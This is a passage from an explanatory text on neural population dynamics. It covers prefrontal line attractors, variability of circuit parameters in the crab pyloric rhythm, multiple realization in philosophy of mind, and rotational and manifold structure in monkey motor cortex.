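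In a two-dimensional sketch of the principle, the horizontal axis is a line attractor, a row of resting points that store the network's running total of evidence. A pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a pulse of colour moves it to (1, −1), so both move it one step to the right. In the motion context, the state then returns to the line along diagonals that fall to the right. It goes from (1, 1) to (2, 0), but from (1, −1) back to (0, 0), so only the motion pulse changes the running total. In the colour context, the diagonals rise to the right, so only the colour pulse changes the total.

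Mante and colleagues call the direction at right angles to the return paths the selection vector. In the sketch, it is (1, 1) in the motion context, so taking the dot product with it adds the two coordinates. The sum stays at 2 as the motion pulse settles and at 0 as the colour pulse settles, so it is a closed summary. The trained network has such a summary close to its line attractor, where a linear approximation works well.

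The evidence that monkeys do the same is weaker. In the network the sensory signals lasted as long as the stimulus, while in the monkeys they faded before the dots disappeared. Monkey F's colour signal was ambiguous and could have been consistent with early filtering. Most of the cells came from separate sessions, so the paths through state space are averages and cannot show whether the population's state on a single trial predicts how it will change next. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found that the coding changes over time, from steady accumulation to rotation. Researchers have since reproduced prefrontal responses during such decisions with models that use only linear dynamics. A network that resembles the data shows only that its mechanism is possible, and Mante and colleagues allowed that the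 brain may use several mechanisms.

### From a method to a doctrine

Some neuroscientists have since made a much stronger claim than the population vector required. Saxena and Cunningham, in *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), described a trend towards seeing populations as "the essential unit of computation in many brain regions". Ebitz and Hayden trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who argued in 1949 that groups of connected cells produce reverberating activity that nobody could understand by studying each neuron in isolation.

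Ebitz and Hayden argue that the population approach depends less on how many cells researchers record than on the questions they ask. Their examples include work on the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, where the direction of the population's state from the origin indicates which object a monkey is seeing. The distance from the origin, which reflects overall activity, predicts how well the monkey will remember the object. A researcher who sorted the cells by their preferred objects would have little reason to add up the activity of all of them. But Ebitz and Hayden don't think that studying populations requires giving up the study of single neurons.

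The two kinds of explanation in this disagreement are now called Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. A Sherringtonian explanation describes cognition in terms of particular neurons and the connections between them. In the classic Sherringtonian account of how monkeys judge moving dots, cells in one visual area respond to motion and send signals to parietal cells, which add up the signals until the total reaches a threshold and the eyes move. A Hopfieldian explanation describes how a population's activity moves through a state space, as Mante and colleagues did for a similar task.

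The two sides disagree about which facts explain thinking directly, though both accept that populations consist of neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, the state space explains the thought, and wiring explains the shape of the state space, much as a traffic jam explains why a bus is late and roadworks explain the jam. Supporters argue that a separate circuit for every combination of ideas would need far too many cells, since ten yes-or-no variables already have 1,024 combinations. They also note that paths through state space look much the same whichever neurons a researcher samples.

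That last observation shows that many cells carry overlapping information, but not that their connections are irrelevant. In the three-neuron network described earlier, changing one weight broke the rule for the total.

### A reply on behalf of single cells

Some neuroscientists still defend single-cell tuning with arguments like these. Barlow's description of a cell included its connections, so evidence that cells work together doesn't refute him. Exclusive-or doesn't refute him either, because cell C, which solved the problem above, is a single cell whose role is easy to state. Physiologists have also found individual neurons in human cortical tissue that compute exclusive-or by themselves.

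The defender can also point out that the population's behaviour comes from the wiring. The weights in Hopfield's network determine which patterns are stable, and those in Mante and colleagues' network determine the selection vector.

But Mante and colleagues had all those weights and the activity of every unit from the beginning, and did not understand the network's method from these alone. They understood it once they had found the line attractor and the selection vector, neither of which is a property of any one unit. This supports the Hopfieldian view about what makes a computation intelligible, but not the further claim that the identities and connections of the cells are secondary in a real brain. To test that claim, researchers need a circuit in which they can identify individual cells, measure their connections and see how much the connections can vary before the function fails.

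## How differently built circuits produce the same rhythm in the crab stomach

Such a test is possible in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of only about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Physiologists understand the connections among these neurons well, according to *BI 130 Eve Marder*, a Brain Inspired interview with the neuroscientist. Researchers can find the same named types of neuron in each animal, and the ganglion keeps producing its rhythms for hours in a dish.

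The faster of its two rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, moves the part of the stomach that filters food particles. In a crab one cycle takes about a second and has three phases:

1. A pacemaker group fires a burst of spikes. It consists of one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, with electrical junctions between them. The burst inhibits the other neurons in the circuit, which fall silent.
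2. When the inhibition wears off, the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron rebounds and fires a burst of its own.
3. The pyloric (PY) neurons, of which a crab has three to five, rebound slightly later. Then the pacemaker fires again.

The wiring explains the order. AB inhibits LP and PY through fast synapses, and PD inhibits them through slow ones. LP receives mostly fast inhibition and PY mostly slow, so LP recovers first.

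A wiring diagram doesn't specify how strong each influence is. That depends on the circuit's parameters, which are of two kinds. The first kind belongs to the cells. A neuron's membrane has several types of ion channel, pores that let charged particles through, and most types open or close as the voltage changes. The maximal conductance of one type measures how easily current flows when all its channels are open, so it rises with the number of channels. The second kind is the strength of each synapse, which is also a maximal conductance. In a standard model the current through a synapse is

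*I* = *g* *s* (*V* − *E*)

where *g* is the strength, *s* is the fraction of the synapse that is open, *V* is the receiving cell's voltage and *E* is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls it. If a synapse of 10 nanosiemens (nS) is fully open, the cell is at −50 millivolts and *E* is −80, the current is 10 × 30, or 300 picoamperes.

### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set these numbers. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons, giving 150 combinations. Seven synapses connected the three cells. Four could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS,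 and the three onto PY could have any of those strengths or 1 nS. That gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 synapse settings and, with the 150 combinations of neurons, 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating all of them took a cluster of computers several months.

A loose test checked the order of firing. The pacemaker had to finish before LP began, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. About four million circuits, or 20 percent, passed. A strict test then compared 15 features of each rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters. Every feature had to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total.

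These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to 100 nS. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1 percent of the passing circuits and is also weak in real animals.

The strict test still accepted cycles from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds long, so some of this variety could have come from accepting different rhythms. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit and looked for others that came within 10 percent of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Most synapses in these groups still ranged over all the strengths tested. The pacemaker was less interchangeable, because the three groups relied on different versions of it.

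Each parameter can vary widely, but the parameters aren't independent. Almost 98 percent of the circuits failed the strict test. Circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed, so the effect of a 30 nS synapse depends on the rest of the circuit.

Models like these show which circuits would work, but animals may use a much narrower range. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues called their own models semi-realistic, and noted that requiring a circuit to work under several chemical conditions might narrow the range. Still, the basic result has held up in other kinds of model. In 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* described a set of model pyloric circuits built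 from much simpler neurons. The neurons fired in the same order and with similar timing in every circuit, yet seven of the 15 parameters each spanned more than 94 percent of the allowed range across the set.

### When the average circuit fails

Physiologists often build a model by measuring each conductance in several animals and using the averages, but the resulting model can fail even if the circuit works in every animal measured. Suppose a circuit works only when the product of two conductances is 4. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) both work, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), fails because its product is 6.25.

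Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found a realistic case in which averaging fails. They built 2,000 model neurons with five randomly chosen conductances and selected the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A new model with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. They also tested 500 models with conductances within one standard deviation of the average, after accounting for correlations, and only 28 percent fired one spike per burst.

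Two conductances determine whether a neuron fires one spike or several. Sodium current drives the voltage up to produce a spike, and one of the potassium currents brings it down again. A second spike requires both conductances to be high, so a neuron fires only once if either is low. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L along the two axes, and their average lies outside the L, among neurons that fire several spikes. Graphs of each conductance on its own showed only that low values were common. A physiologist who measured sodium in one group of animals and potassium in another would therefore miss the pattern.

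Averaging often works, though. Among the neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst, a model with the average conductances fired the right number of spikes. Whether averaging works depends on the shape of the region of parameters that produce the right behavior, which is hard to see when there are dozens of parameters.

### Estimating the region of working circuits

A grid like the one Prinz and colleagues used can't cover many parameters. Five values for each of 34 conductances would require about 6 × 10²³ simulations. Simulation-based inference avoids the grid by drawing random parameter settings from an allowed range. The researcher simulates each setting and reduces the voltages to a few summary statistics, such as cycle length. The researcher then trains an artificial network on these examples to estimate which parameter settings could have produced a given set of statistics. Given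 statistics from a real crab, the network returns a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the posterior. A long, narrow ridge in the posterior would mean that two parameters can compensate for each other.

Much of the recent work has tried to reduce the number of simulations needed. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an earlier analysis of the pyloric model used 18 million simulations. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, used three million simulations and 18 summary statistics, and averaged the estimates of five trained networks. One of its checks tested whether the stated probabilities were accurate on 300 simulations with known parameters. Other methods run simulations in rounds and concentrate each new round on the parameter settings that look promising. *Sequential Neural Score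 Estimation* (2022) used nine rounds and roughly 200,000 simulations to reach a posterior in which 81 percent of samples gave valid summary statistics, where "valid" means only that the model's activity was regular enough to measure.

For one crab recording, *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* simulated a circuit using the average of the posterior, and the simulated voltages closely resembled the real ones. A posterior also depends on the statistics that the researcher chose. If those statistics describe the rhythm at only one temperature, the posterior will include circuits that fail at higher temperatures.

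### What varies between real crabs

Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same named neuron from 22 crabs, and the largest value of each was about three to four times the smallest. Goaillard et al. (2009, *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*) measured several parameters in each animal to connect such variation with the rhythm.

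In recordings of the rhythm from 69 crabs, the average cycle length ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds between animals but hardly changed within an animal. The phases of the neurons' bursts were much more alike across animals. If LP began its burst about 40 percent of the way through a short cycle, it also did so about 40 percent of the way through a long one.

The parameters varied more than the phases did. In 22 crabs, the fast synapse from AB to LP averaged 97 nS in strength (standard deviation 32), and the slow synapse from PD to LP averaged 57 nS (standard deviation 23). A current that a natural hormone switches on in LP varied almost sixfold among 15 crabs. Measurement error can't account for most of this variation. In earlier work from the same laboratory, levels of channel gene activity were similar in the two PD neurons of a single crab but very different between crabs.

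Variation like this has two possible explanations. The exact value of a parameter may not matter, or a change in one parameter may make up for a change in another. The second explanation predicts correlations, and Goaillard et al. found several:

| Quantities compared across crabs | Correlation | Crabs |
|---|---|---|
| AB-to-LP and PD-to-LP synapse strength | −0.46 | 22 |
| PD-to-LP synapse strength and the phase at which LP starts firing | 0.77 | 22 |
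| Hormone-activated current and the phase at which LP starts firing | 0.75 | 15 |
| PD-to-LP synapse strength and hormone-activated current | 0.56 | 15 |

The first correlation would help keep the total inhibition of LP steady. If the two synapses had varied independently, their sum would have had a standard deviation of about 39 nS, but the measured value was 29 nS. Some of the correlation could be an artefact, though, because Goaillard et al. measured one combined current and calculated how much came from each synapse. Any error in that division would make one synapse look stronger and the other weaker.

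In the third correlation, LP fired later in crabs with more of the hormone-activated current, even though that current excites LP and should make it fire earlier. Goaillard et al. suggest that these crabs also had stronger inhibition from PD, which delays LP, and that the extra excitation only partly offset the delay. Someone who inferred the current's effect from the correlation alone would get the direction wrong. Goaillard et al. add that some correlations may be by-products of how cells switch genes on, with no importance for the rhythm. A set of models that behaved like real LP neurons did not show strong correlations among their parameters.

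### Heat, acid and potassium

If crabs produce the same rhythm with different circuit parameters, a change in conditions might disrupt the rhythm in some crabs but not in others. In the toy example, the circuits with conductances (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4. Suppose the rhythm survives for any product between 3 and 6, and a disturbance adds 1 to the first conductance. The first circuit becomes (2, 4) and loses the rhythm because its product is now 8, while the second becomes (5, 1) and keeps the rhythm with a product of 5.

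Temperature is a demanding test of these circuits because it affects every channel and synapse, but not equally. Many biological processes run between 1.5 and 4 times as fast after a rise of 10°C, so that much warming could change the speed of one channel relative to another by a factor of almost three. Even so, the pyloric rhythm keeps its pattern from 7°C to 23°C in nearly all crabs and only speeds up, according to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023). Random searches of model parameters rarely find circuits that can do this, so real crabs probably occupy a smaller region of parameter space than the one that produces the rhythm at a single temperature.

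At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", becoming irregular in a different way in each animal. The crash temperature also depends on the animal's history. Preparations from 2006, 2012, 2016 and 2021 all looked normal at 11°C. By 31°C, those from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was warmer, were still robust.

Changing the acidity gave a similar result. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) changed the pH around 15 ganglia in steps from the normal 7.8 down to 5.5 and up to 10.4. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, about a 500-fold range of hydrogen ion concentration. Outside this range, ganglia from some animals kept a normal rhythm, while those from others weakened or fell silent.

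In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) changed temperature and pH together in ganglia from 29 crabs. Below 23°C, the three-phase rhythm looked much the same in normal, acid and alkaline saline, although the LP neuron fired fewer spikes per burst in alkaline saline at the lowest temperatures. At 23°C, two of eight preparations in acid saline and two of six in alkaline saline had begun to lose the normal rhythm. None of the 15 controls did so below 25°C.

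A single ganglion can also change in ways that don't show in its normal activity. In *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit* (2022), Rue, Alonso and Marder bathed ganglia for 20 minutes in saline with 2.5 times the normal potassium. The PD neurons fell silent, then gradually began to fire again. After 20 minutes in normal saline, their burst frequency and number of spikes per burst were the same as before, but they recovered faster when exposed to high potassium again. In three preparations that spent six hours in normal saline before a fourth exposure, the median time to the first spike fell from 8.8 minutes in the first exposure to 1.4 minutes in the fourth. Twenty minutes of low potassium erased the effect.

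The potassium experiment shows that these features of the rhythm are not enough to predict how the circuit will respond to potassium. Burst frequency and spike counts were the same before and after the first exposure, but the circuit responded differently to a second, identical exposure. The cells had changed in a way that those measurements did not capture.

The evidence that conductances explain the differences between crabs is less direct, because these researchers stressed the ganglia without also measuring their conductances. An animal's thermal history or condition could account for part of the divergence. However, *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response* supports the conductance explanation. Blocking a single current had very different effects on the response to temperature in different crabs, as one would expect if some circuits relied on that current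 more than others.

The other finding comes from models, in which the conductances are known. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) produced 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but widely different values for their 34 conductances. They changed each circuit's conductances by random amounts, 1,000 times for each size of change, and counted how often the rhythm persisted. Although the circuits differed only in their conductances, some tolerated larger changes than others. All 100 were more sensitive to changes in their cells' own conductances than to changes in their synapses.

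### Multiple realization or ordinary variation?

Philosophers had argued about whether different parts can have the same function long before these experiments. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam opposed the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. He argued that if pain were one physical state, every creature that feels pain would have to be capable of that state, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, whose brains differ greatly. Putnam thought it far more likely that pain is a functional state, defined by what it does. According to *Multiple Realizability*, this became the most influential argument against the identity theory.

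In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as psychology and economics. People can pay with coins, notes or cheques, and an economic law may cover all these payments even though they have nothing physically interesting in common. Fodor concluded that such a science can have laws that don't reduce to the laws of physics.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that the argument describes mental states coarsely, so that human and octopus pain count as the same, but describes brains finely, so that any difference in tissue counts as a different kind. Neuroscientists identify corresponding brain areas across species despite such differences, and they use findings from one animal to explain another, which would make little sense if each species did everything in its own way.

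Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro ask which differences make two things distinct realizations of the same kind. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not distinct realizations, because colour has nothing to do with removing a cork. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of toothed wings are better candidates, because they remove the cork in different ways. Polger and Shapiro require that the difference affect how the job is done and exceed the variation expected within a single kind. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) likewise requires the realizers to belong to distinct kinds under an independent classification.

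By these standards, most of the variation between crabs is ordinary. Every crab has the same types of neuron and channel and nearly the same wiring diagram. In each, a pacemaker inhibits two groups of follower neurons, which rebound in a fixed order. A crab with twice as much of one conductance as another still produces the rhythm in the same way.

Some of the passing circuits in the 2004 study had synapses of zero strength, so they lacked connections that others had. Fournier and colleagues compared two circuits in detail and found that a calcium-dependent potassium current contributed little or nothing to the PY neuron's activity in one but clearly contributed in the other. If a different current ends the burst in each circuit, the mechanism differs at the level of currents even though it is the same at the level of cells. The experiment that blocked one current suggests that real crabs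 may differ in this way too, but it doesn't show that a current one crab needs is unnecessary in another.

Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, defends multiple realization on different grounds. She argues that neuroscientists have themselves proposed a biological version of the concept, as an alternative to matching each structure with one function. On that view, biologists can treat the crab circuits as a real case of multiple realization even if philosophers haven't agreed on what makes two mechanisms distinct. The view gives less support to Putnam's argument, which needs creatures as different as people and octopuses to share a mental state, because variation within one species of crab is weak evidence that they do.

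The crash experiments are also relevant to Jaegwon Kim's 1992 objection to Fodor. Kim argued that if physically different systems realize the same kind, they will have different causal powers, so a generalization that holds for some may not hold for the rest. In crabs, a generalization about the order of firing holds from animal to animal, but one about how the rhythm breaks down does not.

The number of circuits that count as producing the rhythm also depends on what the rhythm is required to do. Of the 20 million models, 20 percent fired in the right order, but only 2.2 percent also met numerical limits. Requiring the rhythm to continue in warmer conditions would reduce the share further.

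### Reading function from parameters

A physiologist who knew only that one crab's PD-to-LP synapse had a strength of 57 nS could not predict when LP would fire. With the wiring diagram and all the other parameters, they could find out by simulating the circuit. But Prinz and colleagues had every parameter of their models and still saw no obvious reason why many of the circuits produced the rhythm they did.

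Combinations of parameters can be easier to interpret than single parameters. In the toy example, the product of the two conductances predicts whether the circuit works, but neither conductance does so alone. The balance between fast and slow inhibition plays a similar role in the real circuit. Prinz and colleagues examined two model circuits in which PY fired before LP. In both, the balance was reversed, with mainly slow inhibition onto LP and mainly fast inhibition onto PY. They made sense of the firing order by comparing four synapses with one another.

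This evidence goes partly against the Hopfieldian claim that the identities and connections of cells are secondary. Most individual synapses in the model can change a hundredfold in strength without ruling out a normal rhythm, if the rest of the circuit suits them. But the cells are not interchangeable, because the pacemaker largely sets the period, and working circuits almost never have a strong synapse from LP to PY.

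## Motor cortex described as a dynamical system, 2012 to 2023

Physiologists cannot identify and trace every cell in a monkey's motor cortex as they can in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, so they began with the tuning curves used to compute the population vector. But many cells were hard to describe by a preferred direction. During a single reach, a cell's firing may rise and fall several times, in a pattern that differs between reaches. The reach that drives the cell most at one moment may drive it least a fraction of a second later.

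In the usual reaching experiment, a monkey sees a target but must wait for a signal before moving. Many cells already fire at different rates for different targets during the wait. In *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010) found that the direction for which a cell fires most during the wait is only weakly related to the direction for which it fires most during the reach. This conflicts with the common assumption that preparatory activity is a weak version of the activity during movement, since a cell that fires most for rightward reaches during the wait should then do the same during the reach.

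Physiologists had tried to explain the responses of motor cortex neurons by the position or velocity of the hand, the activity of the muscles, or mixtures of these, and they disagreed about which explanation was right. Mixtures are hard to refute because one with enough variables can fit almost any complicated response.

### A rule in place of a code

The alternative is to treat the motor cortex as a dynamical system, a system whose present state largely determines how it changes next:

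d*x*/d*t* = *h*(*x*) + *u*

Here *x* is the population's state, a point in state space, and d*x*/d*t* is the speed and direction of its movement. The function *h* is a rule set by the circuit, and *u* is input from elsewhere. Preparation sets the starting state, and *h* determines how the state changes from there. Similarly, gravity acts the same way on every thrown ball, but where each one lands depends on its speed and angle of release. On this view, the cells' function is to generate movement, and any tuning they show is incidental.

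If this is right, the population should behave in an orderly way even though single cells do not. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues looked for one kind of order, rotation, because many animals produce movement with rhythmic activity. A swinging pendulum traces a loop on a graph of its position against its velocity. They found similar loops in the state space of 164 neurons from a leech's nervous system while it produced a swimming rhythm of about 1.5 cycles per second. They also found them in the premotor cortex of a monkey walking on a treadmill. Reaching is not rhythmic, so there was less reason to expect a loop during a reach.

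### The 2012 analysis step by step

The reaching data came from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. They included 469 single neurons and a further 364 recordings, some from single neurons and some from multi-units, made with electrode arrays in two of the animals. Two monkeys made straight reaches at different speeds, and the other two made both straight reaches and reaches that curved around barriers. Each of the nine datasets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, or conditions. The analysis had five steps:

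1. Average each cell's firing rate over many nearly identical reaches in each condition, and scale the rates so that the most active cells don't dominate.
2. At each moment, subtract the cell's average across all conditions. If a cell fires at 30, 20 and 10 spikes per second for three reaches, the values 10, 0 and −10 remain. This removes anything the cell does in the same way on every reach.
3. Use PCA to reduce the population's state to six numbers, sampled every 10 milliseconds for 200 milliseconds from about the start of movement-related activity.
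4. Find the matrix *M* that best predicts how the six numbers are changing from their current values, d*x*/d*t* = *Mx*, with the restriction that *M* is skew-symmetric. This means that the entry in row *i* and column *j* is always the negative of the entry in row *j* and column *i*.
5. Find the plane in which *M* produces the fastest rotation, and plot the activity in that plane.

The restriction in step 4 permits rotations and nothing else. In two dimensions the matrix has rows (0, −*w*) and (*w*, 0), which gives

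d*x*₁/d*t* = −*wx*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = *wx*₁

The squared distance from the origin is *x*₁² + *x*₂². Its rate of change is 2*x*₁(−*wx*₂) + 2*x*₂(*wx*₁), which is zero. The point therefore stays at the same distance and, if *w* is positive, circles anticlockwise at *w* radians per second. In six dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix combines up to three such rotations in separate planes. Such a matrix has 15 free entries, compared with 36 for an unrestricted matrix.

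Suppose *w* is 15.7, or 2.5 turns per second, which is about as fast as the rotations in the monkeys. Preparation for reaches A and B leaves the state at opposite points:

| Time | Reach A | Reach B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 100 ms | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 200 ms | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A cell whose firing follows *x*₁ prefers A at the start, has no preference at 100 milliseconds and prefers B at 200 milliseconds. A cell whose firing follows *x*₂ has no preference during preparation but strongly prefers A at 100 milliseconds. Both cells' tuning curves look erratic, although the rule is the same throughout.

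The monkeys' data resembled this picture. The state rotated in the same direction in every condition, even when the reaches went in opposite directions or curved in opposite ways, and the preparatory state largely determined where on the loop the rotation began. The plane with the strongest rotation captured 28 percent of the variance on average. Usually two or three planes had rotations, at different speeds, and together they captured 50 to 70 percent. These figures exclude the shared response that step 2 removed.

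The skew-symmetric matrix predicted the changes in state nearly as well as the best unrestricted matrix, so rotation accounts for most of what a linear rule can predict about these data. But the comparison doesn't measure how accurate either prediction is, because both matrices could miss much of the change.

Churchland and colleagues ran the same analysis on recordings from the monkeys' muscles and on two sets of simulated cells, one tuned to the hand's velocity and the other to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. None of the three showed consistent rotations, but Michaels, Dann and Scherberger later obtained rotations from simulated velocity-tuned cells by giving each cell a different time lag (*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, 2016).

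Reaches at different speeds provided another test. If the activity represented the movement, it should unfold faster when the arm moves faster. But the strongest rotation was slower for fast reaches than for slow ones, at 8.8 versus 9.8 radians per second in monkey A and 12.2 versus 13.5 in monkey B. The activity also traced larger loops during fast reaches.

Larger loops make sense if the muscles' commands are built from rotations. The researchers modelled the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, as the sum of two oscillations with fixed frequencies and with sizes and timings that varied from reach to reach. In one dataset the frequencies were 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second. The model's output had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the recorded muscle activity in every dataset they modelled. However, they fitted five parameters separately for each reach, so the close fit shows that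 rotations could produce the muscle activity but is weaker evidence that they do.

*Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS* reports rotational dynamics like the monkeys' in two participants with ALS, who moved a cursor with a finger on a touchpad. Rotation is not a general property of areas involved in movement, though. In *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018) found prominent rotations in the motor cortex during reaching but hardly any in the supplementary motor area, where many single cells have similarly complex responses.

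### Preparing without moving

If preparation sets the starting point, the motor cortex must be able to change its state without moving the arm, even though some of its cells project to the spinal cord. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) proposed that the changes in different cells cancel out. According to Lebedev's (2017) commentary on the paper, the standard explanation had been that preparatory activity is too weak to cross the threshold for movement.

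Suppose a muscle's drive is the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and both neurons fire at 20 spikes per second, so the drive is 40. If the first rises to 30 and the second falls to 10, the drive is still 40. Changes in the direction (1, −1) are called output-null because they don't affect the drive. If both neurons instead rise to 25, each changes half as much, but the drive rises to 50. Changes in this direction, (1, 1), are called output-potent. Unlike the threshold explanation, which depends on how large the change in drive is, this explanation depends on which combination of cells changes.

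Many such changes are possible in a large population. If ten muscles each respond to a weighted sum of 100 neurons, at least 90 of the 100 dimensions are output-null. Kaufman and colleagues used recordings to estimate the relation between cortical and muscle activity, and found that the changes in motor cortex during preparation largely cancelled in their effect on the muscles. They also found evidence that the same mechanism limits how much of the premotor cortex's preparatory activity reaches the primary motor cortex. Lebedev objected that the model appears to contradict some earlier results.

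Output-null activity can still determine the later drive to the muscles. Suppose that in the rotation example the muscles respond only to *x*₂. During preparation the state is (1, 0) for reach A and (−1, 0) for reach B, so the drive is zero for both. A hundred milliseconds after the rotation begins, the drive is 1 for A and −1 for B, measured relative to the average reach. No one could have predicted this difference from the drive during preparation alone. In this model, the pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) is a closed description as long as the input is known, but the drive by itself is not.

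In this example, the rule gives a velocity of (0, *w*) at (1, 0), so without an input the state would start to rotate at once. A constant input of (0, −*w*) would hold it still, and removing that input would start the reach. Churchland and colleagues did not know what produces the rotation in a real monkey. It could come from connections within the motor cortex or from loops through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. Feedback from the moving arm could not explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the rotation, because the hand had not yet moved.

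### Learning new uses for old patterns

Population activity might stay near a low-dimensional surface simply because the monkeys make only a few kinds of movement. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether the activity could leave the surface when doing so would earn the monkeys a reward. They used a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded neural activity directly into cursor movement. The experimenters choose how the interface converts activity into movement, so they know exactly which patterns would succeed.

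Two monkeys, J and L, used 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex to move a cursor to one of eight targets, with almost no hand movement. At the start of each day, the researchers estimated a ten-dimensional manifold from how the units' activity rose and fell together. The interface converted the units' activity into ten latent variables, then converted these into the cursor's velocity. Once a monkey controlled the cursor well, the researchers scrambled one of these two steps.

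Suppose, for example, that two neurons always rise and fall together, so their activity stays on a line, and that the cursor's velocity is the sum of their departures from their average rates. A within-manifold change could reverse the sign of that sum, and the monkey could then succeed by producing the pattern for "left" when it wants to go right. An outside-manifold change could make the velocity depend on the difference between those departures, and the cursor would then stay still until the monkey learned to fire one neuron without the other.

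In the experiment, a within-manifold change shuffled the ten latent variables, and an outside-manifold change shuffled the units. Monkey J then had 600 trials to adapt and monkey L had 400. The researchers scored learning from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for a full return to the earlier level of control. Across 42 within-manifold and 54 outside-manifold sessions, both monkeys learned far more in the within-manifold ones. When the researchers restored the original mapping, performance dipped briefly after within-manifold changes, as expected if the monkeys had adapted to them, but not after outside-manifold changes.

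The two kinds of change were similar in other ways that could have affected how hard they were to learn. They impaired control equally at first, moved the mapping by similar angles and required similar shifts in the units' preferred directions. The outside-manifold changes did create many more possibilities to search through, because they shuffled dozens of units rather than ten variables. For monkey L the researchers removed this difference by shuffling the units in ten groups, and the gap in learning remained.

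This is stronger evidence than a low-dimensional plot, because the manifold predicted what the monkeys would fail to learn. The Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a later experiment from the same laboratories, which found that monkeys learn in the short term by attaching existing activity patterns to new cursor movements. Sadtler and colleagues limited their conclusion to learning over hours and thought several days of practice might expand or turn the manifold. They also presumed that the limits on learning came from the circuit's connections, which they did not measure. The limits could equally come from the inputs a monkey can send to its motor cortex.

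### The same paths through different cells

A monkey can make the same reach for years, but an electrode array doesn't record the same neurons for that long. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020), Gallego, Perich and colleagues asked whether the population's activity stays the same as the recorded neurons change. They recorded from six monkeys reaching to targets, over periods from about three weeks to two years.

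Latent variables are hard to compare across days because a new sample of cells gives new axes. Suppose that at four moments on the first day one latent variable takes the values 0, 1, 0 and −1, and another takes 1, 0, −1 and 0. On a later day PCA might return the same two series in the opposite order. The first variables from the two days then have a correlation of 0, but swapping the axes on one day raises it to 1. Canonical correlation analysis finds the best such match automatically, by choosing the weighted combinations of each day's variables that correlate most strongly with each other.

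The researchers divided the correlation between days by the correlation between two sets of trials from the same day, so a score of 1 means the activity is as similar across days as within a single day. In the motor cortex of one monkey, the score was 0.38 before alignment and 0.93 after it. Alignment also made the activity usable by a decoder trained on a different day. In one example from the premotor cortex, a classifier predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right on 73 percent of trials when trained and tested on the same day. When it was trained on one day and tested on another, it was right on 23 percent of trials using the recorded units and 54 percent using aligned latent variables.

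Searching for the best match between two recordings may make them look more similar than they are. Gallego and colleagues raised this concern and tested it by simulating cells with the directional tuning measured on each day. The simulated cells aligned less well than the real ones, so stable tuning for movement did not account for the whole result. Distorting the activity nonlinearly also weakened the alignment. But the method can undo any linear change, so it could not detect a linear change that happened in the brain between recordings.

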